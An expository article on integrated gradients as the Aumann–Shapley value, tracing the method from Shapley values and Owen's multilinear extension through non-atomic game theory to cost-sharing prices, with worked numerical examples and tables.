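# Integrated gradients and the Aumann–Shapley value

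## The attribution problem, the Shapley value and path integrals

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. The user picks a reference input, draws a straight line from it to the actual input, and adds up the model's gradients along that line. This gives one number for each input feature, such as a pixel or a laboratory measurement, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brought the method into machine learning, but Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley had already set out the formula in a 1974 book on games with a continuum of players. Economists later used it, as the Aumann–Shapley method, to divide joint costs among customers.

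Integrated gradients is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that many practitioners also use to explain models. The two give the same numbers for some functions but not for others. Both address the attribution problem, which can be stated without referring to neural networks.

### Dividing a change among the features

Let $F$ be a function of $n$ features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Suppose the features change from a starting point $x'$, called the baseline, to a final point $x$. The attribution problem is to divide the resulting change in the function, $F(x) - F(x')$, among the features. An attribution gives each feature a number, its share of that change.

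In cost sharing, the baseline is usually zero demand, $x$ lists what each customer ordered, and $F$ is the cost of serving them. In a neural network, $F$ is typically the score of a single class, and the baseline represents the absence of information. For object recognition, Sundararajan and his co-authors propose an all-black image. The baseline helps define the question, so a different baseline can rightly produce a different answer. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what he could change. A baseline with the applicant's age leaves age out of the explanation, because age does not differ between the two.

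For a linear function $F(x) = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$ the division is obvious: feature $i$ receives $b_i(x_i - x_i')$. The natural extension to other functions replaces $b_i$ with the partial derivative at $x$. This works for very small changes but fails badly for large ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) illustrates the failure with a firm that buys a good abroad. The firm's expenditure is $a \cdot p \cdot c$, where $a$ is the amount bought, $p$ is the foreign price per unit and $c$ is the exchange rate. Between two quarters $a$ rises from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12 and $c$ from 1 to 1.5, so expenditure rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying the derivatives at the final point by the changes gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

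Taking the derivatives at a different point does not solve the problem. Derivatives at the starting point give a sum of 47, and derivatives at the midpoint give 84.625, which is closer but still wrong. The gradient at the end can even be zero when the function has changed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the only feature would get no credit for the increase.

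The deeper difficulty is interaction between features. Suppose a portfolio earns $r \cdot w$, a rate of return times the amount invested. If both factors change, the total change is

$$w'\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta w + \Delta r\,\Delta w .$$

The first term belongs to the return and the second to the amount, but the third arises only because both changed. According to Sun and Sundararajan, conventional performance analysis reports this third term separately as slack. An attribution that accounts for the whole change has to divide this term between the return and the amount.

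One approach is to change the features one at a time and record how much $F$ changes at each step. These changes always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order. In the firm's case, the amount accounts for 1 of the 86 if it changes first, but 18 if it changes last, when the price and the exchange rate are already high. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same difficulty for analysts explaining the gap between two runs of a forecasting system. The first remedy it considers is the Shapley value.

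### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives every coalition $S \subseteq N$ a worth $v(S)$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains $v(S)$ as the amount that the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He had proposed his rule for dividing the total worth $v(N)$ in 1953. Put the players in a random order, all orders being equally likely, and let them join one by one. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average amount by which $i$ raises the worth of the coalition already present:

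$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after, out of $n!$ orders.

In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield but does not work it, and peasants work but own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and that one peasant working the field raises a crop worth 6 while two raise a crop worth 9. The landlord adds 0 if he comes first, 6 if he comes second and 9 if he comes last, so his value is the average, 5. The peasants are alike, so they share the remaining 4 equally.

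Shapley also derived the rule from axioms. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives a version with three. First, the value must not depend on the players' names. Second, the value of a sum of two games must be the sum of their values. Third, if only the members of a coalition $T$ affect any coalition's worth, their values must add up to $v(T)$. With $T = N$, the third axiom makes the values add up to the total, and with $T = N \setminus \{i\}$, it gives a player $i$ who never contributes a value of zero. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms.

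To apply the rule to a function, treat the features as players. A coalition's features take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline:

$$v(S) = F(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

Here $v(\emptyset) = F(x')$ need not be zero, but the formula contains only differences of $v$, so the constant drops out. The result is the baseline Shapley method, which economists call the Shapley–Shubik method. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) describes it as the Shapley formula applied to stand-alone costs, meaning the cost of serving each group of customers by itself.

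In the firm's case, the change in the amount bought adds 1 if it comes first, 12 if only the price has changed before it, 1.5 if only the exchange rate has, and 18 if it comes last. These four cases have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the amount is assigned about 8.58. The same calculation assigns about 62.33 to the price and about 15.08 to the exchange rate. Apart from rounding, the three add up to 86.

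One way to model a feature's absence is to switch it back to a single baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists two others, which are averaging $F$ over many possible reference inputs and taking the expected output given the features that are present. Each defines a different game, and in general a different Shapley value. The single-baseline version suits comparison with integrated gradients because both methods then start from the same $F$, $x$ and $x'$.

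### Path methods

Derivatives at a single point failed because the gradient changes on the way from $x'$ to $x$. The repair is to keep track of it all the way. Choose a smooth or piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The path method for this curve gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\;\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

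Over a short stretch of the path, feature $i$ moves by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$, and the partial derivative converts that movement into a change in $F$. The integral collects these small changes. Their sum over all features is always right, by the gradient theorem:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = F(x) - F(x').$$

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has derivative 1 up to $x = 1$ and 0 afterwards. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 2 gives 1, which equals the function's change over that interval.

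The proof requires the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the path, which is a stronger condition than existence almost everywhere in the whole space. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The partial derivatives of $F$ don't exist where $x_1 = x_2$, which is true at every point on this line, so the path integral is undefined.

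### Edge paths and the diagonal

The points $x'$ and $x$ are opposite corners of a box with $2^n$ corners, one for each coalition $S$ of features that have taken their actual values. Each ordering of the features gives a path from $x'$ to $x$ along the edges. On the edge from $S$ to $S \cup \{i\}$, only feature $i$ changes, so the integrals for the other features are zero and the integral for $i$ is the difference in $F$ between the two ends. This equals $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the marginal contribution in the Shapley formula. The baseline Shapley method is therefore the average of $n!$ path methods, one for each ordering.

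The Aumann–Shapley method takes one path instead, the diagonal of the box, $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. All features move together, each at a constant rate, and the attribution becomes

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

Applied to a model, this is integrated gradients.

Take $F = x_1^2x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the total change is 1. If $x_1$ moves first, $F$ stays at zero, because $x_2$ is still zero; then $x_2$ moves and receives the whole change. If $x_2$ moves first, $x_1$ receives everything. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 1/2 to each. On the diagonal both features equal $t$, and

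$$A_1 = \int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The gap arises because the Shapley value depends on $F$ only at the corners of the box, where $x_1^2x_2$ is indistinguishable from $x_1x_2$. The square makes a difference only in the interior. For a product of powers with a zero baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the diagonal divides the change in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that occur. Their *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, where $x_1$ receives a share of 100/101 under the diagonal and one half under the Shapley value. They consider the diagonal's division much more equitable, which is reasonable if the intermediate values of the features mean something. If each feature can only be on or off, the exponent describes behavior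 at inputs that cannot occur, and equal shares look better.

*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) uses Stokes' theorem to show when the path matters. With two features, the attributions to $x_1$ along two paths that do not cross differ, up to sign, by the integral of the mixed derivative $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the region between the paths. For $x_1^2x_2$, the mixed derivative is $2x_1$, and its integral is 2/3 over the triangle below the diagonal and 1/3 over the triangle above. These are the differences between the attributions to $x_1$, which are 0 when $x_1$ moves first, 2/3 on the diagonal, and 1 when $x_1$ moves last. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the features do not interact and every path gives the same attributions.

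Sun and Sundararajan, and also Sundararajan and Najmi, describe a construction that connects the edge paths to the diagonal. It divides the movement of each feature into $m$ equal steps, treats every step as a separate player, and computes the Shapley value of this larger game. The orderings correspond to random staircases through a grid inside the box, and the staircases concentrate around the diagonal as $m$ grows. For $x_1^2x_2$ the share of $x_2$ is $1/3 + 1/(6m)$, which is 1/2 for $m = 1$, 5/12 for $m = 2$, and 1/3 in the limit. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which builds an explanation method on this refinement, reports a permanent bias of 0.167 for the equal split on a synthetic benchmark whose exact answer is 1/3 and 2/3. This bias is the difference between 1/2 and 1/3, and it counts as an error only if the diagonal is already accepted as the standard.

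### Completeness, dummy and linearity

Three properties recur in every comparison of these methods, under names that vary with the field.

| Property | Requirement | Game theory | Cost sharing | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ | Efficiency | Budget balance | Completeness, sometimes efficiency |
| Dummy | A feature on which $F$ does not depend receives zero | Dummy player or null player | Dummy | Dummy; Sensitivity(b) in the 2017 paper |
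| Linearity | The attributions of $\alpha F + \beta G$ are $\alpha$ times those of $F$ plus $\beta$ times those of $G$ | Additivity or linearity | Additivity | Linearity |

Additivity is weaker than linearity because it covers only plain sums $F + G$, not sums with arbitrary weights. Friedman and Moulin assume additivity and dummy for the cost-sharing rules they study in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. Additivity is useful in practice because it lets an analyst treat separate processes separately. If a firm's total cost is the sum of two plants' costs, the firm's attributions are the sums of the plants' attributions. Completeness gives the attributions a unit, so an attribution of 3 means 3 units of the total change.

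Every path method has all three properties. Completeness follows from the gradient theorem. Dummy holds because if $F$ does not depend on feature $i$, the partial derivative with respect to that feature is zero, and so is its integral. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are linear. A weighted average of path methods keeps these properties as long as the weights do not depend on $F$, so the baseline Shapley method has them too.

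The three properties therefore do not determine whether to use the edges or the diagonal. Both methods also give equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal baselines and equal values, so adding this as a fourth condition does not help. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy all four conditions once features can vary continuously. For example, mixtures of the two methods satisfy them, and for $x_1^2x_2$ these mixtures can give $x_1$ any share from 1/2 to 2/3.

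## Values for games with a continuum of players, 1972–1974

The baseline Shapley method averages over paths along the edges of the box from $x'$ to $x$, while the Aumann–Shapley method follows the diagonal. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the edge average is also an integral along a diagonal, but of a different function. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), Aumann and Shapley derived the diagonal integral of the original function from axioms that closely resemble those for the Shapley value.

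### Owen's multilinear extension

A finite game gives a worth to each coalition, and a player is either in a coalition or out of it. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, allowed for cases in between. Suppose each player $j$ joins independently with probability $x_j$. The expected worth of the resulting random coalition is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{S\subseteq N}\;\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-x_j)\;v(S).$$

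If every $x_j$ is 0 or 1, the coalition is not random and $f$ equals $v$. $f$ is also linear in each variable separately. Only one function has both properties, and Owen named it the multilinear extension of $v$.

Because $f$ is linear in $x_i$, its partial derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the value of $f$ at $x_i = 1$ minus its value at $x_i = 0$. This is the expected amount that player $i$ adds to a random coalition of the others. If all the others join with the same probability $t$, a particular coalition $S$ of $s$ other players forms with probability $p_S(t) = t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, so the partial derivative at $(t,\dots,t)$ is

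$$\sum_{S\not\ni i} p_S(t)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The next step is to integrate over $t$ from 0 to 1. Integration by parts raises the exponent of $t$ by one and lowers the exponent of $1-t$ by one, and repeating it until only a power of $t$ remains gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}.$$

This is the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula. Therefore

$$\phi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

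The variable $t$ also has a natural meaning as a time. Suppose each player arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, chosen uniformly and independently. Then all orders of arrival are equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player has already arrived with probability $t$. Both sides of the integral formula above give the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, one by averaging over $i$'s arrival time and the other by counting orders.

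Shapley's landlord and his two peasants show the formula at work. With crops worth 6 and 9 and joining probabilities $x_L$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the extension is

$$f = 6x_Lx_1 + 6x_Lx_2 - 3x_Lx_1x_2 .$$

The landlord's partial derivative on the diagonal is $12t - 3t^2$, which integrates to 5. Each peasant's is $6t - 3t^2$, which integrates to 2. Listing the orders gave the same values.

Owen presented the extension partly to help compute the values of large games, which have too many orders of players to list. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing datasets, describes a sampling method based on his formula. The method draws $t$ at random, includes each other player with probability $t$, records what player $i$ adds, and averages over many draws. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) applies the same formula to the features of a model.

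Despite Owen's result, the baseline Shapley method and integrated gradients can give different attributions. For $F = x_1^2x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the multilinear extension is $x_1x_2$, so Owen's integral gives the equal split. Integrated gradients uses the same diagonal but differentiates $x_1^2x_2$ itself. The two methods agree if $F$ is already multilinear.

### Players too small to matter alone

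Owen's diagonal belongs to a finite game. Aumann and Shapley reached theirs by starting from games in which no individual player matters. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives the example of a company with a few large stockholders and an "ocean" of small ones. A small stockholder has almost no influence alone, but the small stockholders together may decide a vote. A model that lists them all is unwieldy, and its exact results depend on how many there are. A continuum of players removes this detail, much as a physicist treats water as a continuous fluid. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), a RAND Corporation memorandum that preceded the book, mentions using such games to model mass phenomena in economics.

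The set of players $I$ is now an interval such as $[0,1]$, and the coalitions are its measurable subsets. A measure $\mu$ gives each coalition a size, which might be its share of the votes, the land or the labor. The measure is non-atomic if, as with length, every coalition of positive size splits into two smaller coalitions of positive size. A single player then has size zero. A stockholder with 10% of the shares would be an atom, because one stockholder can't be split into two voters.

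Since a single player usually receives nothing, the value has to give shares to coalitions. It turns a game $v$ into a new function $\varphi v$, where $\varphi v(S)$ is the total that the members of $S$ receive, and the shares of two disjoint coalitions add up to the share of their union. The obvious way to define $\varphi$ would be to put the players in a random order, as in a finite game. Aumann and Shapley proved in their book that no probability distribution over the orderings of a continuum makes this work, even for well-behaved games. They therefore started from four axioms:

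- Linearity: $\varphi(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\varphi v + \beta\,\varphi w$.
- Efficiency: $\varphi v(I) = v(I)$, so the shares exhaust the worth of the whole population.
- Symmetry: relabeling the players relabels their shares in the same way. A relabeling is any one-to-one map of $I$ onto itself that is measurable in both directions.
- Positivity: if adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth, no coalition receives a negative share.

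A dummy axiom is not on the list. On the spaces that Aumann and Shapley studied, the dummy property follows from the other four.

### From the axioms to the diagonal

The simplest games depend on a single measure. Let $\mu$ be non-atomic with $\mu(I) = 1$, and let $v(S) = f(\mu(S))$ with $f(0) = 0$. Neyman outlines the argument that determines the value. A relabeling that preserves every coalition's size leaves $v$ unchanged, so by symmetry it must leave $\varphi v$ unchanged too. The only additive functions that survive all such relabelings are multiples of $\mu$, and efficiency fixes the multiple:

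$$\varphi(f\circ\mu) = f(1)\,\mu .$$

Each coalition's share is proportional to its size, whatever the shape of $f$. By the same rule, if a measure $\nu$ has total size $m$ instead of 1, the game $\nu^3$ has the value $m^2\nu$.

This rule and linearity are enough to divide $x_1^2x_2$ without mentioning a path. Represent each feature by its own mass of players, who together carry the feature from 0 to 1. Let $a(S)$ be the fraction of the first feature's players in $S$, and $b(S)$ the fraction of the second's. The game is $v = a^2b$, which is a combination of cubes:

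$$a^2b = \tfrac16\bigl[(2a+b)^3 - 2(a+b)^3 - 6a^3 + b^3\bigr].$$

The measures $2a+b$ and $a+b$ have total sizes 3 and 2, so their cubes have the values $9(2a+b)$ and $4(a+b)$. The cubes of $a$ and $b$ have the values $a$ and $b$. Adding these up gives

$$\varphi v = \tfrac16\bigl[18a + 9b - 8a - 8b - 6a + b\bigr] = \tfrac23\,a + \tfrac13\,b,$$

which is the answer from the diagonal.

The baseline Shapley method also satisfies linearity, efficiency and a symmetry condition, but gives 1/2 and 1/2. The two calculations differ only in how they divide the term $(2x_1+x_2)^3$, which equals 27 at $(1,1)$. The continuum axioms give 18 to $x_1$ and 9 to $x_2$. With two indivisible players, $x_1$ adds 8 if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so the Shapley value is 17 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$. This difference of 1 in each player's share, divided by 6, is the gap between 2/3 and 1/2.

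Symmetry is a stronger condition for a continuum of players than for finitely many. In the game $(2a+b)^3$, a relabeling can exchange a group of the first feature's players with a group of the second's that is twice as large, because the two groups have the same weight in $2a+b$. Symmetry then requires the two groups to receive equal shares. Two indivisible players with different weights cannot be exchanged this way, so symmetry doesn't restrict how they divide the total of 27. Whether the continuum axioms suit a model's features depends on whether it makes sense to break each feature into small units and compare units across features.

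For a general game built from measures, let $v(S) = f(\mu_1(S),\dots,\mu_n(S))$, where $f$ is continuously differentiable with $f(0) = 0$ and each $\mu_j$ is non-atomic with $\mu_j(I) = 1$. The formula, which Aumann and Shapley had already announced in their memorandum, is

$$\varphi v(S) = \sum_{j=1}^n \mu_j(S)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

The coalition receives the value of the integral for each unit of the $j$-th quantity it holds. If the measures have totals other than 1, the integral uses the derivative at $(t\mu_1(I),\dots,t\mu_n(I))$ instead.

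Integrated gradients is a special case. Give feature $j$ its own group of players $I_j$ and spread $\mu_j$ over that group alone. For a coalition holding the fraction $y_j$ of each group, let the worth be

$$f(y) = F\bigl(x_1'+y_1(x_1-x_1'),\dots,x_n'+y_n(x_n-x_n')\bigr) - F(x').$$

The group $I_j$ holds all of the $j$-th quantity and none of the others, so it receives the integral of $\partial f/\partial y_j$ along the diagonal. By the chain rule this equals $(x_j - x_j')$ times the integral of $\partial F/\partial x_j$ from $x'$ to $x$.

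Many economic games have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. The partial derivatives of $f$ are then the same all along the diagonal, and each coalition receives the marginal product of its inputs at full scale. Shares computed from derivatives at the final point add up to the total output for these functions, though they greatly overshot it for the importing firm. Neyman reports that if $f$ is also concave and differentiable, as in a market, the value coincides with the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could obtain alone.

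### Which games have a value

Neyman states that no value satisfies the four axioms on the space of all games with a continuum of players, so a value can only be defined on smaller spaces. The central one is $pNA$, which contains all linear combinations of powers of non-atomic probability measures and every game that such combinations can approximate arbitrarily well. The distance between two games is the variation of their difference, which measures how much that difference can rise and fall in total as a coalition grows. A game $f(\mu(S))$ with a single measure belongs to $pNA$ exactly when $f$ is absolutely continuous, which means that $f$ is the integral of its derivative. Every continuously differentiable function of several non-atomic measures also belongs to $pNA$.

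Aumann and Shapley's book proves that there is exactly one value on $pNA$. The uniqueness proof begins with powers of measures, for which symmetry and efficiency determine the value. Linearity extends the result to linear combinations of these powers. Positivity makes the value continuous on $pNA$, so that nearby games have nearby values, and this continuity extends the result to the remaining games.

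Existence requires a separate argument because a game can have several representations. For example, $a^2b$ can be written as a combination of powers in other ways, and all of them must give 2/3 and 1/3. Neyman outlines a proof that uses Lyapunov's theorem on non-atomic measures. By this theorem, for any $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a coalition that contains exactly the fraction $t$ of every measure, and a slightly larger coalition that contains the first one plus a small extra amount $\varepsilon\mu_j(S)$ of each measure. If the worth never falls as a coalition grows, the larger coalition is worth at least as much as the smaller one. Averaging over $t$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that the share of $S$ cannot be negative. The difference between two representations of the same game represents the game that is zero everywhere. Neither this game nor its negative ever falls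 as a coalition grows, so every share in it must be zero, and the two representations give the same value.

The book proves the same result for a larger space, $bv'NA$, which also includes functions with jumps, as long as they are continuous at 0 and 1. Majority voting is the standard example. A coalition is worth 1 if its share of the votes reaches a quota $q$, and 0 otherwise. By the rule for a single measure, every coalition receives a value equal to its share of the votes. Quotas of 51% and 90% therefore give the same division, provided no voter is large enough to count as an atom.

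A value that is unique on one space of games may not be unique on a smaller space inside it. Hart and Neyman (1988), in *Values of non-atomic vector measure games*, show that the axioms alone do not even guarantee that the value of a game built from measures is a combination of those measures. The division of $a^2b$ relied on other games, such as $(2a+b)^3$, so the axioms constrain the value less on a space that leaves those games out. A uniqueness theorem for an attribution method likewise depends on the class of functions to which its axioms apply.

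Two recent papers on machine learning apply the theory to inputs defined on a continuum. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) considers models that predict a number from a whole curve. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) considers neural operators, which are networks that take a function over a region of space as input. The players are the points of the region. Several smooth weighting functions each define a measure, which assigns to a coalition the fraction of the function's total weight that falls inside it. These measures have densities, so they have no atoms, and a coalition's worth is a continuously differentiable function of its measures. The game therefore belongs to $pNA$, and the paper obtains existence, uniqueness and the diagonal formula from the 1974 theorem.

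### Why only the diagonal matters

The axioms lead to the diagonal, but Owen's arrival times explain more clearly why the rest of the box does not affect the value. In the staircase construction, the players are $k$ equal steps per feature, which here arrive at random times. At time $t$, the fraction of a feature's steps that have arrived has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/k$, so at $t=1/2$ the standard deviation is 0.05 with 100 steps and 0.005 with 10,000. A new step therefore joins a large random sample of the steps, with nearly the same fraction $t$ of every feature. A coalition with 90% of one feature and 10% of another is possible but almost never occurs. The new step adds approximately its size times the partial derivative at $(t,\dots,t)$, and averaging over its arrival time gives the diagonal integral.

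For $x_1^2x_2$ the calculation is short enough to do exactly. Let $A$ be the fraction of the first feature's steps that have arrived when a step of the second feature arrives at time $t$. The step adds $A^2/k$, and there are $k$ such steps, so their combined share is the expected value of $A^2$, averaged over $t$. The expected value of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so

$$\int_0^1\Bigl(t^2 + \frac{t(1-t)}{k}\Bigr)dt = \frac13 + \frac{1}{6k} = \frac{2k+1}{6k}.$$

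| Steps per feature, $k$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Standard deviation of $A$ at $t = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first term of the integral is the value given by the diagonal, and the second is the effect of sampling error. This error is largest when $k = 1$, because $A$ is then always 0 or 1. The change in the shares comes entirely from splitting $x_1$. If only $x_2$ is split, $A$ is still 0 or 1 and the share of $x_2$ stays at 1/2.

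Sun and Sundararajan state the convergence from edge paths to the diagonal for functions that meet some basic regularity conditions. A result in Neyman's chapter makes this precise. Continuous differentiability is enough, and the steps need not be equal. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a size $\delta$ such that, if every player is smaller than $\delta$, each player's Shapley value differs from the diagonal formula by at most $\varepsilon$ times the player's size. Because this bound is proportional to size, the total error stays small even for a large coalition.

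If the Shapley values of the finite games converge to the same limit however the players are divided more and more finely, that limit is the asymptotic value of the game. Every game in $pNA$ has an asymptotic value, and it agrees with the value from the axioms. Neyman's chapter also covers a voting game that shows how strongly the value can depend on the diagonal. A bill needs 55% of the votes in one chamber and 60% in another, and each chamber has a continuum of small voters. When voters arrive in a random order, the proportion who have arrived is nearly the same in both chambers, so the 55% requirement is almost always met first. The members of the second chamber therefore receive the entire value, even though the bill cannot pass without the first. If the two quotas are equal but not one half, the game has no asymptotic value.

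In their book, Aumann and Shapley ask whether this dependence on the diagonal follows from the axioms. Neyman (1977) proved in *Continuous Values Are Diagonal* that it does for every continuous value, so two games that agree on all coalitions close to a perfect sample must have the same value. He also showed that discontinuous values exist.

### Kinks and jumps on the diagonal

The value depends only on what happens near the diagonal, so a game with a kink there can fail to have an asymptotic value. Aumann and Shapley's book shows this for $\min(\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3)$, the output of a recipe that needs equal amounts of three ingredients, each held by a separate group of small players. An additional player raises output only by bringing the scarcest ingredient. In a large random sample of players, the three amounts are nearly equal, and chance determines which is scarcest. If the players in all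 three groups are equally small, each ingredient is scarcest a third of the time. If the first group's players are much larger than the others, the amount of its ingredient fluctuates far more, so that ingredient is scarcest about half the time and each of the other two about a quarter. Dividing the players more finely does not remove this difference as long as the first group's players remain much larger than the others.

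Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, for which integrated gradients is undefined between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, also has its kink along the diagonal. A kink that the diagonal only crosses does not make integrated gradients undefined, because it affects a single value of $t$.

Jean-François Mertens extended the diagonal formula to less regular games in *Values and Derivatives*, published in 1980. His first change was to integrate before differentiating:

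$$\varphi v(S) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to0^+}\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^{1-\varepsilon}\bigl[f(t\mu(I)+\varepsilon\mu(S)) - f(t\mu(I))\bigr]\,dt ,$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of measures. In majority voting, $f$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the quota $q$, and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so the original formula would give every coalition nothing. In the new formula the bracket equals 1 while $t$ is within $\varepsilon\mu(S)$ below $q$, and 0 otherwise. The integral is $\varepsilon\mu(S)$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $\mu(S)$, as the axioms require.

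*The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (Mertens, 1988) handles kinks such as the one in the recipe by replacing the derivative on the diagonal with an average of derivatives at random points around it. Relabeling the players does not change the distribution of these points, so the average respects symmetry. For the recipe, the only division that satisfies both symmetry and efficiency gives each group a third.

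## Cost sharing and the theorem on paths, 1978–2004

In 1978 Billera, Heath and Raanan used the value of a non-atomic game to set telephone rates. Their paper, *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, concerns an organization that buys services in bulk and recovers the cost from many small users. The rates had to be fair and cover the whole bill. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, report that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone billing.

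Reservoirs, airports and corporate overheads raise the same problem. In the preface to the edited volume *Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) writes that the shares typically must add up to the exact cost, and that there is typically no objective basis for tracing the cost to particular products. One chapter cites a 1981 study in which 80% of the surveyed firms divided some central management and service costs among their divisions. It also concludes that methods from the theoretical literature had so far had little effect on accounting practice, so Cornell was an exception.

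### Prices as average marginal costs

To get from games to prices, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, imagine several types of corn piled into one heap. The heap is a continuum of players, and the worth of any part of it is the cost of producing that part. The value gives every part of the heap a share of the total cost, and the price of a type of corn is the share that falls on one unit of it. Let $q = (q_1,\dots,q_n)$ be the quantities demanded and $F(q)$ their cost, with $F(0) = 0$. The Aumann–Shapley prices are

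$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tq)\,dt ,$$

and the agent who demands $q_i$ pays $q_ip_i$. One can picture a firm that builds up its output from nothing to $q$, always in the final proportions, and records the marginal cost of each good along the way. The price is the average of these marginal costs. For a firm with a single good it equals $F(q)/q$, the ordinary average cost. *Cost sharing*, a paper on non-differentiable cost functions, accordingly describes Aumann–Shapley prices as the natural extension of average cost pricing to several goods.

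The obvious alternative is to price each good at its marginal cost at the final output. Under constant returns to scale, these prices equal the Aumann–Shapley prices. Otherwise, they generally recover more or less than the total cost.

Samet and colleagues give an example with two depots that hold 20 units each and two destinations, A and B, that need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the cheap depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B. Shipping it from the expensive depot costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies B from the cheap depot and A from the expensive one, at a total cost of 20,300. If each destination paid for the routes it uses, A would pay 1,000 per unit and B only 15, although A is cheaper to reach from either depot.

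The Aumann–Shapley prices are the marginal costs averaged as both demands grow together. Up to the halfway point, the cheap depot serves everyone, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. After that, the cheap depot's stock has run out, so an extra unit for A comes from the expensive depot and costs 1,000. An extra unit for B still comes from the cheap depot at 15, but it forces a unit for A to come from the expensive depot, which adds 990, so the marginal cost for B is 1,005. Each phase covers half of the growth, so the prices are 505 for A and 510 for B.

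| Rule | Price per unit at A | Price per unit at B | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the routes used | 1,000 | 15 | 20,300 |
| Marginal cost at the final output | 1,000 | 1,005 | 40,100 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 505 | 510 | 20,300 |

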